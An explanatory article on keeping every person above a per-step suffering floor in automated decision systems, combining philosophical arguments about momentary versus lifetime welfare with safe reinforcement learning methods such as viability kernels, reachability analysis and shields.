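# Shields and control barrier functions for keeping everyone above a suffering floor at every step

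## What is a per-step suffering floor?

A per-step suffering floor is a rule that forbids an automated system from ever letting a person's wellbeing drop below a set level, no matter how much doing so would benefit other people or the same person later. Within that limit, the system makes decisions that affect many people over time and pursues some overall aim, usually the greatest total welfare. For example, a hospital scheduler under this rule could not leave one patient in agony for an afternoon to shorten a hundred mild waits.

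Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about whether justice concerns only whole lives or also how people fare at particular times. Engineers have developed ways to keep a machine within a limit at every instant, such as a robot's minimum distance from an obstacle. No known system enforces a floor on suffering, so the engineering results all concern other hazards.

### A system that decides step by step

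The usual model of such a system is the Markov decision process. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building social values into automated allocation, gives the example of a bus operator that serves a city centre and a suburb with 13 buses. Six normally run in the city and three in the suburb, which leaves four spare. The state is the situation the operator faces, including whether city demand is moderate or high that day. An action is a choice the operator can make, here where to send the spare buses. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. ("Markov" means that nothing earlier affects these chances.) A reward is a number that the system receives at each step. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, for instance "send every spare bus to the city when demand is high". Solving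 the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

States can describe people as well as traffic. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) presents a model for homelessness policy in which a state holds a person's characteristics, resources and needs. The transition probabilities can represent how able the person is to turn an option into a result. If an action is impossible for someone, their state doesn't change. Each person makes their own decisions in this model, whereas a planner would need a single state containing everyone's circumstances.

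Now give each person i a wellbeing function w_i(s), a number for how well that person fares in state s, low when the person suffers. A system that maximises total welfare looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ_t Σ_i w_i(s_t),

the wellbeing of all people added up over all steps. (Designers often add a discount factor, which makes later steps count for less.) Nothing in this sum protects anyone in particular. One person's agony is acceptable whenever it buys enough elsewhere. The per-step floor adds a condition:

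w_i(s_t) ≥ m for every person i and every step t.

The system may then maximise the sum only among policies that meet the condition. The states in which everyone is at or above m form the safe set, and a step at which someone is below m is a breach. Being in the safe set means only that no one is below m now, so methods that enforce a floor aim at a smaller set, the viability kernel, which contains the states from which some policy can keep everyone at or above the floor from then on.

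### Per-step, cumulative and lifetime limits

Other limits resemble a per-step floor but permit very different outcomes. For example, suppose one person's wellbeing is scored from 0 to 10 in each of four periods, with a floor of 3.

| | Sequence A: 5, 4, 6, 5 | Sequence B: 9, 9, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 20 | 20 |
| Total suffering, counted as 10 minus wellbeing | 20 | 20 |
| Lifetime floor: total wellbeing of at least 16 | met | met |
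| Cumulative limit: total suffering of at most 24 | met | met |
| Per-step floor: never below 3 | met | broken in periods 3 and 4 |

Cumulative limits are common in safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn a policy by trial and error under safety constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven forms of constraint, and a cap on expected total cost is among the most popular. The total cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one sum.

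Such a cap lets good periods offset bad ones, as in sequence B. Because the cap applies to an expectation, it also lets runs with little suffering offset runs with a lot. For example, a policy that causes no suffering in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 units in the remaining run has an expected total of 1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about isolated unsafe actions, which a policy can take while staying within its expected budget. And if the total covers many people, one person can bear all the suffering.

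*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) closes the first leak by counting only the excess of a cost c over a threshold τ at each step, so steps below the threshold can't offset those above it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for costs that depend on both the state and the action. A wellbeing floor m fits this form if wellbeing is scaled from 0 to 1, the cost of a state is 1 minus the wellbeing of the worst-off person, and τ is 1 − m. The cost then stays within the threshold exactly when everyone is at or above the floor. But this guarantees the floor at every step only if the total excess allowed is zero. On the 0-to-10 scale, sequence B falls short of the floor by 2 in each of two periods, so any allowance of 4 or more would permit it.

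A limit on the harm to each person may not protect them at every step. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives ways to maximise total welfare subject to a bound on the harm to each individual. The paper defines welfare as an average over all the decisions the system will face in use, so better outcomes in other decisions can offset a very bad one for the same person.

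An example in Hall and colleagues shows that judging burdens at each step can favor a different choice from judging their totals. A controller must twice assign a task to two agents. If one agent takes it, that agent bears a burden of 10 and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears 8. Suppose the aim is to keep the largest individual burden low. Judged step by step, splitting is better, because the largest burden is 8 instead of 10. Judged on totals, taking turns is better, because each agent ends with 10 instead of 16. A per-step cap of 8 would force the split both times, raising the combined burden from 20 to 32. Hall and colleagues add that a plain sum of burdens gives the same ranking either way, so a system that only adds up welfare cannot distinguish per-step from total judgments.

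### Why guard moments?

Dennis McKerlie, the philosopher who drew attention to this question in 1989, imagined a city whose young residents live well and whose elderly residents are isolated and neglected in crowded, poor retirement homes. Everyone passes through both stages, so every resident in effect lives sequence B, and all their lives are equally good. McKerlie thought the city plainly unjust, but someone who wants whole lives to be equal has no complaint, nor does someone who gives priority to the worst-off lives. Someone who wants every life to contain enough has no special reason to start with old age.

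Critics have answered that the example is persuasive for other reasons, namely that the elderly in it lack dignity and that segregation creates unequal status. Ben Davies, in *Health(care) and the temporal subject*, replies with a simpler case, measured in years of life weighted by health, where 1 is a year in full health and 0 is death. Adali lives at 0.2 a year until forty and at 0.8 for the next forty years, a total of 40. Bilal lives at 1 until forty, then has an accident and drops to 0.1 for the next forty years, a total of 44. If only one treatment is available when both are forty, every lifetime measure favours Adali, yet Bilal faces four decades of extreme ill health. Davies asks the reader to grant only that Bilal has some claim to the treatment, which is hard to deny. Granting this means that how badly off someone is at a given time matters in itself, though other considerations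 may still outweigh it.

The case is stronger for pain. Davies argues that people want relief from pain mainly because it hurts now, and that compensation at another date often cannot make up for what they went through. McKerlie (1997), in *Priority and Time*, holds that reducing suffering is especially valuable when the suffering is intense, which explains why one should help the person in the worst pain even if the same effort would remove more pain from someone who suffers less. McKerlie also compares a person in severe pain with another who is in less pain but whose present life is worse overall. A principle based on overall wellbeing at a time seems to send the painkiller to the second person. This matters for the choice of w_i, because if the function is a general score of how someone's life is going, a patient in severe pain with a loving family and a secure income may be well above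 the floor. A suffering floor therefore needs a function whose value other goods cannot raise while the pain lasts.

Robert Nozick's theory of rights provides a further argument for a floor. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person and are not counted in the sum of good and bad results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, on this account, one may not kill an innocent person even to prevent three other killings. Nozick's reason was that only separate people exist, with no larger social entity whose good could make up for what one of them loses. A per-step floor is a similar constraint, since no amount of welfare elsewhere justifies a breach. But Nozick's argument supports only the floor's ban on trade-offs between people. It leaves each person free to trade pain at one time for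 benefit at another, so it gives no reason to prefer a momentary floor to a lifetime one. Nozick's rights are also negative. They forbid inflicting harm, whereas a floor obliges the system to prevent suffering that illness or bad luck would cause.

### Brief pain for a long benefit

Defenders of the lifetime view point out that people reasonably choose some suffering. Suppose a patient's wellbeing over four steps will be 4, 4, 4, 4 without an operation and 4, 1, 8, 8 with it. The operation adds 5 in total and affects nobody else, but a system with a floor of 3 must refuse it. This is a stronger objection to the floor than any trade between people, because the rule makes the person it protects worse off and benefits no one.

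Davies lists other considerations in favor of the lifetime view, collected by the philosopher Juliana Bidadanure. One is that the same person lives the whole life. Another is that past choices and compensation seem relevant to present complaints. For example, someone who spent the month's money at the cinema has less to complain about at the end of the month. The third is that any period shorter than a life looks arbitrary.

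Davies answers the last point by assessing each moment, which is too short to contain further ups and downs. An engineered system cannot quite do this, because it runs in steps whose length a designer picks. The bus operator's step is a day. If w_i records the average over a day, a person can spend an hour in agony and still get a tolerable score, so the per-step floor works like a lifetime view on the scale of a day. Short steps avoid this problem but also count breaches so brief that some philosophers would ignore them. Davies considers a woman whose life is excellent except for one instant of intense agony, and holds that there is still a reason to prevent the agony, though other reasons may outweigh it.

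The lifetime view also doesn't have to add up welfare across steps. Velleman observes in *Well-Being and Time* that people prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, other things being equal, and that no sum can express this preference about trends. Most people would choose welfare levels of 1, 1, 9, 9 over 9, 9, 1, 1, though the totals are equal. Each sequence breaches a floor of 3 twice, so counting breaches doesn't distinguish them either.

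### Extreme suffering only, or exceptions by consent

One reply is to set m very low. A floor is a principle of sufficiency, which requires that each person have enough and doesn't compare people. It therefore already avoids a problem with momentary equality, which would require two patients facing similar painful operations to have them at the same time. Davies suggests tolerability as the threshold, the point at which the sufferer can no longer bear the situation. The rule then doesn't cover ordinary discomfort, effort and disappointment. However, some treatments hurt intolerably for a while, so a low floor reduces the problem of the operation without removing it.

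Davies's principle is also weaker than a per-step floor. It makes claims below the threshold much stronger, but other claims can still defeat them, and Davies rejects giving momentary claims absolute priority. Even Nozick left open whether rights must yield to avert "catastrophic moral horror". The philosophical literature thus supports a heavy weight on extreme suffering more firmly than an absolute ban. The best argument for the ban may be practical. An optimiser that weighs breaches heavily will still accept one when the gain is large enough, and a system that serves millions of people will often find gains that large.

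The other reply is consent. In Nozick's theory, a boxer waives the right not to be hit, and a patient could waive the floor in the same way. Wachi and colleagues describe seven constraint forms, one of which lets the threshold change from step to step, so a designer could lower m for one patient during one operation. The waiver would cover only that patient's pain and would never permit trading it for someone else's benefit. Infants and unconscious patients cannot give this waiver.

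Consent is hard to reconcile with the reasons for protecting people at each moment. If what matters is the person suffering now, consent given yesterday has little authority once that person begs for the treatment to stop. Davies holds that people below the threshold can have a claim to help even when they freely chose the hardship, as with a motorcyclist who crashed without a helmet, but allows that one might hold people to hardships they carefully planned. A waiver that the patient can withdraw at any step would respect both the earlier consent and the present suffering as far as possible, though halfway through an operation there may be no quick way to bring the patient back above the floor.

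### Origins in robotics and formal verification

Techniques for enforcing limits at every step come from work on machines. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of autonomous cars avoiding collisions, where the constraint must hold at each instant and a single violation is an irreversible failure. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds limits on torque, altitude bounds for small drones and a maximum drug dose at each administration. It describes such constraints as significantly harder than cumulative ones, because the policy must stay within the safe region at every step, whatever random outcomes occur.

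Wachi and colleagues connect the strict every-step constraint to control barrier functions, which come from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. They link shields to safety rules written in formal languages such as linear temporal logic, which can express statements like "this never happens". Computer scientists use such languages in formal verification, which proves whether a program or machine can reach a forbidden state.

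Of these examples, the drug dose is the closest to suffering, but the system sets the dose directly and can only influence the patient's pain. A collision ends the task, but a person can recover after falling below a suffering floor, so it matters how far they fall and how long they stay there.

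## Why must a momentary floor look ahead?

The decision that causes a breach often comes well before the breach. A system that checks only whether everyone will be above the floor at the next step can therefore pass every check until no action can prevent a breach. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and moving too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once.

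### A decline that a one-step check misses

Suppose that care changes a person's trend, meaning how fast their wellbeing is rising or falling, and that wellbeing itself follows one step later. A painkiller that takes an hour to work behaves like this, as does the insulin from a pump. Write w for wellbeing, v for the trend and u for the action, with a prime for the value at the next step:

w′ = w + v

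v′ = v + u, where u is −1, 0 or +1.

Setting u = +1 gives full relief, u = 0 leaves the trend unchanged, and u = −1 makes it worse, for instance because the system sends the person's nurse to another ward. The floor is 0.

Someone at w = 6 with v = −3 will have a wellbeing of 3 at the next step whatever the system does, because u doesn't appear in the equation for w′. The table shows what happens after each first action if the system gives full relief at every later step.

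| First action | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = +1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u = 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| u = −1 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −4 | −6 |

All three actions pass a one-step check. A two-step search rules out u = −1, but only a three-step search shows that u = 0 also makes a breach inevitable. An optimiser that can use the relief better elsewhere will choose u = 0 if the check allows it. The person is then at w = 3 with v = −3, and all three actions pass again, since each leads to w = 0. One step later all three fail, so the one-step check never separates good actions from bad ones.

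Someone who starts at w = 5 with the same trend will fall below the floor under every policy. Full relief gives 5, 2, 0, −1, and anything less is worse. In general, if the trend is −k, full relief makes wellbeing fall by k, then by k − 1, and so on down to 1, which adds up to k(k + 1)/2. The floor can hold only if

w ≥ k(k + 1)/2.

If a person's wellbeing w is steady or rising, w ≥ 0 is enough. If it is falling by 3 per step, w must be at least 6. The minimum rises to 21 for a fall of 6 per step and 55 for a fall of 10. The system must therefore act on a fast decline while the person is still far above the floor.

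Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, model a car approaching an obstacle, which has the same structure. The distance at the next step depends on the car's current speed, so braking now affects the distance only from the step after that.

### The viability kernel

In the example, the states with w ≥ 0 form the safe set, and those that also satisfy w ≥ k(k + 1)/2 whenever the trend is −k form the viability kernel. For any system with a floor m, the kernel is the set

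K = { s : some policy, starting from s_0 = s, gives w_i(s_t) ≥ m for every person i and every step t }.

The kernel comes from viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within limits. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that it is needed because a rule that only keeps a system out of failure at each step may eventually become impossible to obey. From a state in the safe set but outside the kernel, such as w = 5 with v = −3, a breach is unavoidable. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls states outside the kernel "unviable" and says they lead to failure in finite time.

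*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) illustrates this with a toy spaceship that has five states. State 5 is a crash, and in state 4 the ship hasn't crashed but cannot avoid crashing, so the kernel consists of states 1, 2 and 3. From state 3 the ship can stay safe forever but can never return to 1 or 2. A person could similarly be stuck just above a suffering floor for good, because being in the kernel guarantees nothing better than staying above the floor.

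When people share resources, the kernel for the whole group is smaller than the set of states in which each person is inside their own kernel. Suppose A and B are both at w = 1 with v = −1, and the system can relieve only one of them at each step. It could keep either one from falling below the floor if it didn't also have to relieve the other. If it relieves A first, A's wellbeing settles at 0, but B's falls to 0 and then to −1. If B starts at 2 instead, the system can relieve A first and then B, and neither falls below 0.

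A system that knows the kernel needs to look only one step ahead, as long as it checks that the next state is in the kernel and not merely in the safe set. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action kernel-preserving if it keeps the next state in the kernel against every disturbance. Every state in the kernel has at least one such action, so a system that starts inside and always picks one will always have another available. In the example, when the trend is v = −3, only full relief is kernel-preserving at w = 6. At w = 10, u = 0 also qualifies, and at w = 20 all three actions do. Shields use this test to decide which actions to block. The longer lookahead happens beforehand, when someone computes the kernel.

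### Working backwards from a breach

Xiong and colleagues give a recursion that finds unavoidable-breach states, which they call potentially unsafe, in a task that lasts H steps. Let U be the set of states that violate the limit, here those in which someone is below the floor. The recursion starts with U_H = U at the last step and works back to the first:

U_h = U_{h+1} ∪ { s : every action can lead from s to a state in U_{h+1} }.

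"Can lead" covers any outcome with a probability above zero. The safe actions at step h are those that cannot lead into U_{h+1}. A policy that never breaches the floor exists exactly when the starting state is outside U_1.

Applied to the example, each pass of the recursion adds one step of look-ahead and raises the wellbeing that a declining person needs:

| Trend | No look-ahead | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
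|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| −4 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Each row stops rising at k(k + 1)/2. If there are finitely many states and the transition rules don't change over time, the sets U_h always stop growing after enough passes, and the states outside them form the viability kernel. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) uses a similar procedure on a grid of states and actions. It starts with every state-action pair that avoids immediate failure, deletes the pairs that lead outside the current set of states, then deletes the states with no pairs left, and repeats until nothing changes.

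The number of states limits such methods. One person with 50 possible levels of wellbeing and 9 possible trends has 450 possible states, but ten people who share the same staff have 450^10 combined states, or about 3 × 10^26. Nobody can list them all, so large systems need an approximation.

The recursion also requires knowing which states each action can lead to. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm learns this as it runs. It assumes every action is safe until observed transitions show otherwise, so it breaks the limit while it learns. Over T steps in an environment with S states, the total violation grows roughly with √(ST), so the average per step shrinks towards zero. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. In a system that looks after people, these early violations would be real suffering, which is a strong reason to learn the dynamics from records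 or simulations first.

### The worst future violation

Reachability analysis, another approach from control theory, replaces the yes-or-no question of kernel membership with a number. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the safety value of a state under a policy as the largest violation that will ever occur from there. For a suffering floor, the violation in state s is the shortfall of the worst-off person:

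h(s) = m − min_i w_i(s).

This is positive when someone is below the floor and negative when everyone is above it. The best achievable safety value is

V*(s) = min over policies of max over t of h(s_t),

and the viability kernel, which Yu and colleagues call the largest feasible set, contains exactly the states with V*(s) ≤ 0. If each action has a single known result s′, the function satisfies an equation that links each state to its successors:

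V*(s) = max { h(s), min over actions of V*(s′) }.

Either the worst moment is now, or it lies ahead and the system should choose the action that makes it least bad. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but this equation takes a maximum, so no number of good steps can offset one bad step.

In the example, a person with wellbeing w and trend v = −k has V* = k(k + 1)/2 − w. At w = 6 and v = −3, all three actions give a wellbeing of 3 at the next step, but the states they lead to have values 0, 3 and 7. When a breach is unavoidable, V* also gives its depth. With the same trend, wellbeing falls 1 below the floor from w = 5 and 3 below it from w = 3, even under the best policy.

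A system that always minimised the safety value would give everyone full relief and pursue nothing else. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only at the edge of the kernel. Their method therefore maximises ordinary reward while keeping the safety value at or below zero, and minimises the safety value only in states where a violation is unavoidable.

A neural network can learn such a function from experience, without a list of all the states, but its boundary will be approximate. Hao and colleagues tested a related function on the braking car. To find the true boundary, they simulated maximum braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds. The learned boundary followed the true one closely over most of the grid, with larger errors in states the system had seldom explored. Such errors matter for a suffering floor because a system that normally works well will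 seldom encounter severe crises, so it will have the least data about them.

The same test shows that limits on cumulative cost can fail. Hao and colleagues' policy stopped in time from all 15 starting states. Three of the four comparison methods, all of which limit expected total cost, did not stop in time from at least one.

### How large a penalty keeps an optimiser away

A designer might prefer to leave the optimiser unconstrained and subtract a penalty for each breach. The penalty then has to outweigh anything the system could gain on the way to the breach. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large it must be for systems in which each action has only one possible result.

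A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every sequence of actions leads to one. A further assumption is that there is a horizon H*, a number of steps within which any irrecoverable state must lead to a violation. In the wellbeing example, someone with trend −k who is just short of the required wellbeing can stay above the floor for k − 1 steps and breaches it at step k, so H* equals the size of the steepest decline that can occur. If declines could be arbitrarily steep, no H* would exist.

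Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the weight of each successive step. A violation in this model is permanent, and the system receives −C at every step from then on. An action that leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max for H* steps and −C afterwards. A safe action can earn at least r_min forever. The safe action is always better if

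C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^{H*} − r_max.

Discounting reduces the weight of distant breaches, so the penalty C has to grow exponentially with the delay H*. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100 and 23,000 when it is 1,000.

People, however, can recover after a breach. If the system pays C once and then earns r_max again, the same comparison requires

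C > (r_max − r_min) / ((1 − γ) γ^{H*}) − r_max,

which is about 110 instead of 0.11 when H* is 10. And if the reward is everyone's total wellbeing, the gap between r_max and r_min grows with the number of people. A penalty that protects a patient in a ward of ten may not protect the same patient in a system that serves a million.

Even a large enough penalty guarantees only that an optimal policy avoids violations, and a learned policy is rarely optimal. Thomas and colleagues' practical algorithm uses a learned model to predict short futures and penalises those that end in a violation. On simulated walking and running robots, it caused far fewer violations than several methods that learn without a model, but it did not eliminate them. Predicting 10 steps ahead worked slightly better than predicting 5. Longer predictions may reveal more dangers, but they are less accurate because each error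 feeds into the next prediction.

### How far ahead is enough?

The look-ahead has to cover the longest delay between the last action that could prevent a breach and the breach. For a car, this is its stopping time. For a hospital patient, it might be the six hours between 6 p.m., when the last anaesthetist goes home, and midnight, when the painkiller wears off. Six hours is 6 steps for a system that decides every hour and 360 for one that decides every minute. Short steps prevent an hour of agony from being averaged away, but they make exhaustive search much harder. With three possible actions at each step, there are 729 sequences of 6 steps and more than 10^171 sequences of 360.

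A search that looks too few steps ahead accepts some states from which a breach is unavoidable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a finite-horizon viability kernel, which excludes only states from which failure within a set number of steps is unavoidable with high probability. For example, a search that looks three steps ahead accepts a state with a person at w = 9 and v = −4, even though that person will fall below the floor at the fourth step.

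Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, gave early evidence of what a short look-ahead can do. They wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 video games and tested agents trained with the leading methods of the time. All the agents broke 24 of the rules. Their shield simulates the game a fixed number of steps ahead and forbids any action that has no safe continuation of that length. If no action has a safe continuation, the shield lets the agent's own choice through.

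With a look-ahead of five steps and no retraining, two shielded agents obeyed all the rules that depend only on recent actions. One such rule is not to let a gun overheat, which an agent can always obey by holding fire at the last moment. But one of them still broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run. In the game *Bowling*, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss. Searching that far ahead is impractical because the games have up to 18 actions, so even five steps allow up to 1.9 million sequences. The shield usually avoids most of the five-step search by trying the agent's own plan first.

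In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) varied the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps in five simulated environments, with 100 runs for each setting. Their shield normally allows an action only if the estimated chance of a violation within the look-ahead is at most 5%. In the "crossroads" environment, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but is dangerous. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in.

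| Look-ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 steps | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 steps | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At the crossroads, extra look-ahead had no effect until it reached the length of the road, so a designer who tried every setting up to 75 steps might have concluded that it didn't matter. In the gravity environment, safety improved gradually as look-ahead increased, but at 200 steps the agent earned almost no reward. One likely reason is that a 5% limit on risk over 200 steps is much stricter than the same limit over 6. In the other three environments, the share of unsafe episodes varied by less than two percentage points.

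Relying on learned predictions also limits how far ahead a shield can usefully look. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot together with a neural network that predicts whether the robot will fall within a given number of steps. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes than in training. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best overall. Predictions 50 steps ahead were harder to learn and often too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions, so the shield intervened more and the robot's success rate was sometimes lower.

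A shield can also look ahead over whole behaviours instead of single steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this with options, which are behaviours, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left", that run until some stopping condition is met. A neural network learns from experience to estimate the probability that every step of an option will be safe. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by this estimate and rescales the results, so the agent seldom picks dangerous options. The shield needs no model of how the environment behaves.

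Ascari and colleagues tested the shield in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal during school hours. On one map, the agent had to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, so braking at the last moment could fail. Over 500,000 training steps, averaged across ten runs, the option shield led to 75% fewer violations than a shield that checked only the next step. With safety estimates learned beforehand, the reduction was 98%. Agents with either kind of shield learned a nearly optimal route. On a larger map that required a long detour, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. With the option shield and prior estimates, the agent learned to reach the goal and committed almost no violations.

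These results depend on correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and four hand-written options. The estimate also covers only the option itself, not what follows it. In the wellbeing example, an option that withholds relief for two steps from w = 6 with v = −3 ends at exactly 0 without a breach, but the breach follows one step later. To enforce a floor with options, a designer would also have to check that each option ends inside the viability kernel.

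## How does a shield block actions?

A shield checks the actions open to an optimiser and lets through only those that keep the next state inside the viability kernel. It works the same way for any optimiser, which helps when the optimiser is a large neural network that nobody can fully inspect. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, such as a controller that shares one resource between two clients. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to systems that learn by trial and error and therefore try actions whose effects they don't yet know.

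### From a floor to a list of permitted actions

The construction starts with a written rule. In linear temporal logic, where G means "always", the floor for n people is

G (w_1 ≥ m and w_2 ≥ m and … and w_n ≥ m).

Keeping everyone above a suffering floor at every step is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. "Everyone in pain eventually gets relief" is not a safety property, because relief might still come however long someone has waited. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, explains that shields struggle with such rules because any intervention may be premature. Adding a deadline, such as "relief within five steps", turns the rule into a safety property.

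Safety properties can also limit how long something lasts. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' rules forbids a robot from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A designer could also forbid more than two consecutive steps of moderate pain, but the model would then have to include a count of those steps.

The next step is to model the parts of the world that affect whether the rule is kept. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, but the model leaves out energy use because it doesn't affect safety. The model contains no probabilities. It must include everything that can happen, and it may include things that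 can't, though this makes the shield more cautious. For a suffering floor in a hospital, the model could leave out finances, but it would need to include each patient's wellbeing, how it is changing and the available staff.

The designer then treats the environment as an opponent in a safety game. At each turn, the system picks an action and the opponent picks any outcome the model allows. The system wins if it never leaves the safe set. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the opponent does. This region is the viability kernel under worst-case outcomes, and the backward recursion described earlier finds it in time proportional to the size of the model.

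For the tank, the rule and the model combine into a game with 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield opens the valve until the level reaches at least 4 litres.

The wellbeing example becomes a game if something outside the system's control, such as a bad night, can lower a person's wellbeing by 1 at any step:

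w′ = w + v − d, where the opponent sets d to 0 or 1

The trend changes as before. In the worst case d is always 1. Someone with trend −k then needs a wellbeing of at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, compared with k(k + 1)/2 before. For a trend of −3, the shield permits these actions:

| Permitted actions | Wellbeing needed without bad nights | Wellbeing needed with bad nights |
|---|---|---|
| Full relief only | 6 to 8 | 10 to 13 |
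| Full relief or no change | 9 to 12 | 14 to 18 |
| All three | 13 or more | 19 or more |

Caution about bad nights therefore makes the shield step in earlier. Even someone whose wellbeing is steady now needs a reserve of 1.

### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the learner chooses and replaces it if it isn't permitted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, derives both from the same solution to the safety game, so they block the same actions.

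A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the learner but needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, but someone must decide which action it substitutes for a forbidden one. For example, if a person is at w = 15 with a trend of −3, bad nights are possible, and the optimiser proposes to make the trend worse, the shield could substitute either full relief or no change.

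In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic construction, the shield replaces a blocked action with an arbitrary permitted one. They also let the learner rank its actions, in which case the shield picks the highest-ranked permitted action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests other options, such as a fixed fallback like braking, the least risky action, or the permitted action that the learner values most. With a suffering floor, the choice of replacement partly determines how far above the floor people are, so a designer shouldn't leave it arbitrary.

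### The guarantee and minimal interference

The shield prevents every breach of the floor if the system starts in the winning region, the world does only what the model allows, the shield receives the correct current state, and nobody switches it off. This holds during and after training, however badly the learner performs. Under the same conditions, the shield always has at least one action to permit.

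A good shield must also interfere as little as possible, since blocking almost everything would often be safe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) makes this precise with the maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows everything that any winning strategy allows. This strategy blocks an action only if allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield has this property. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and where the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove.

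A shield's interference is minimal only relative to its model. A less precise model rules out fewer bad outcomes, so the shield blocks more actions that would have been harmless.

Minimal interference also leaves the optimiser free to make people less comfortable, as long as they can still be kept above the floor. In the example with bad nights, the shield lets the optimiser worsen the trend of someone at w = 19 who is already falling by 3 per step, because a rescue is still possible. An optimiser that gains by withholding care could keep people as close to the floor as the worst case allows. Whether people do better than that depends on the optimiser's own objective.

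### Shielded learning experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on small simulated tasks, including two grid worlds, a car driving around a block, the water tank and the submarine game *Seaquest*. The times they report for computing a shield were a few seconds at most. In the grid worlds, only unshielded agents broke the safety rules and received penalties. In the smaller one, raising the penalty for unsafe actions did not help the unshielded agent, which then failed to reach the highest reward. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

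In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. The *Seaquest* shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. The 2018 conference version by Alshiekh and colleagues replaced *Seaquest* with a game like *Pac-Man*, in which the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first attempt onwards.

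Könighofer and colleagues later trained a simulated delivery drone in a space it shared with a second drone, which they modeled as actively trying to collide with it. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed to earn a similar reward, and it never crashed. A shield can speed up learning because the learner doesn't have to discover the dangers for itself, but it can also slow learning by keeping the learner away from informative states.

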